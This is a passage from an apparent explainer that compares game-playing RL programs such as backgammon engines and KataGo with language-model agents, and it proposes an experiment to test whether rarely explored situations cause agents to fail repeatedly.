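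To measure avoidance, researchers would first have to make the agent begin a plan it seldom chooses and compare the results with those of its usual plan. They would then train it on the neglected plan and see whether the ranking of the two plans reversed. Until someone does this, the case for avoidance in agents rests mainly on the analogy with games.

### How agents differ from game programs

| | Backgammon and Go programs | Language-model agents |
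|---|---|---|
| Experience before reinforcement learning | Usually none | Large amounts of human text |
| Starting situations | Mostly one standard position | Many different tasks |
| Opponent in training | A copy of the same program | None in most tasks |
| Trying a situation again | Cheap and exact | Possible in a test environment, seldom elsewhere |
| Final result | The rules decide it | A test, a judge or later events decide it |
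| Ways to think longer | Search with the same network | Written reasoning, tools and fresh attempts |

Pretraining does the most to weaken the argument from rarity. PureTD learned about backgames only from its own games, whereas a language model is also trained on accounts of problems that never appear in its reinforcement learning. It may already be able to solve those problems and need only a few examples to start doing so. But human text has gaps too, because people tend to publish finished work and seldom write down every failed attempt in a project that took weeks.

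The lack of an opponent has both an advantage and a drawback. Unlike an opponent in self-play, a computer does not share the agent's misjudgements, so a wrong command fails however confident the agent was. But no opponent improves along with the agent or looks for its weaknesses, so developers have to keep finding harder tasks.

Language-model agents are also less limited in what they can calculate, because they can write out intermediate results or run a program, while a Go network has to judge a ladder in a fixed number of layers.

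The difference in how success is defined may matter most. A backgame has a true equity, even when nobody can compute it, but a research proposal may have no single correct value, because its worth depends on what people want and on what others discover in the meantime. Without one, an error is hard to tell apart from a difference of opinion, and its size and direction can't be measured.

### Where the comparison helps and where it misleads

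The comparison with games is useful because it helps developers know where to look for failures. An agent with a good average score may still fail every task of a certain class, and more attempts by the same agent would not expose the cause. The comparison also suggests starting training from the situations where the agent fails. On the table tasks, matching the training to the situation turned complete failure into near-complete success.

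The explanation from games is misleading if it is used to blame every repeated failure on a gap in training, since the cause may be a broken task or a lack of skill. Newer language models also solve many tasks that earlier ones failed, whereas large rings in Go remained a weakness through years of general improvement. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that no theory can yet predict how performance declines on long tasks, so there is no better theory to prefer over the explanation from games, but that explanation has not yet passed a test on language-model agents.

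Such a test could begin by collecting failures that recur. Researchers would save the state just before each failure and restart the agent from there 20 times. An agent with a 30% chance of success would fail all 20 less than once in 1,000 cases, so this would remove most of the bad luck. They would group the remaining situations by type, check that each task is solvable, and keep half of every group for testing. Copies of the agent would then receive the same amount of extra training on different material:

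1. ordinary tasks
2. the saved situations, with scores from the agent's own attempts
3. the saved situations, with correct continuations by people or a stronger model
4. later points in the same tasks, close to the end, followed gradually by earlier ones

The second copy would need credit for partial progress, since a group of attempts that all fail completely provides no training signal. If it improved on the unseen situations much more than the first copy, rarity would be the likely cause. If only the third improved, the agent's own attempts were not good enough to learn from, as GNU Backgammon's developers suspected of their rollouts. If only the fourth improved, that would suggest the long horizon was the cause. If none of them improved, the model might lack the capacity or the information it needs, and the next step would be to try a larger model or a new tool.

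If the first copy did as well as the others, ordinary training would already be repairing the failures, and the comparison with games would add little. Researchers would also need to test any apparent repair by searching for new variations of the failure, since KataGo's networks defended against old rings but lost to new ones. The procedure requires tasks that can be restarted from a saved state and scored reliably. It would suit software tasks well, but not choosing a research project, where a single result may take months and judges may still disagree about it.
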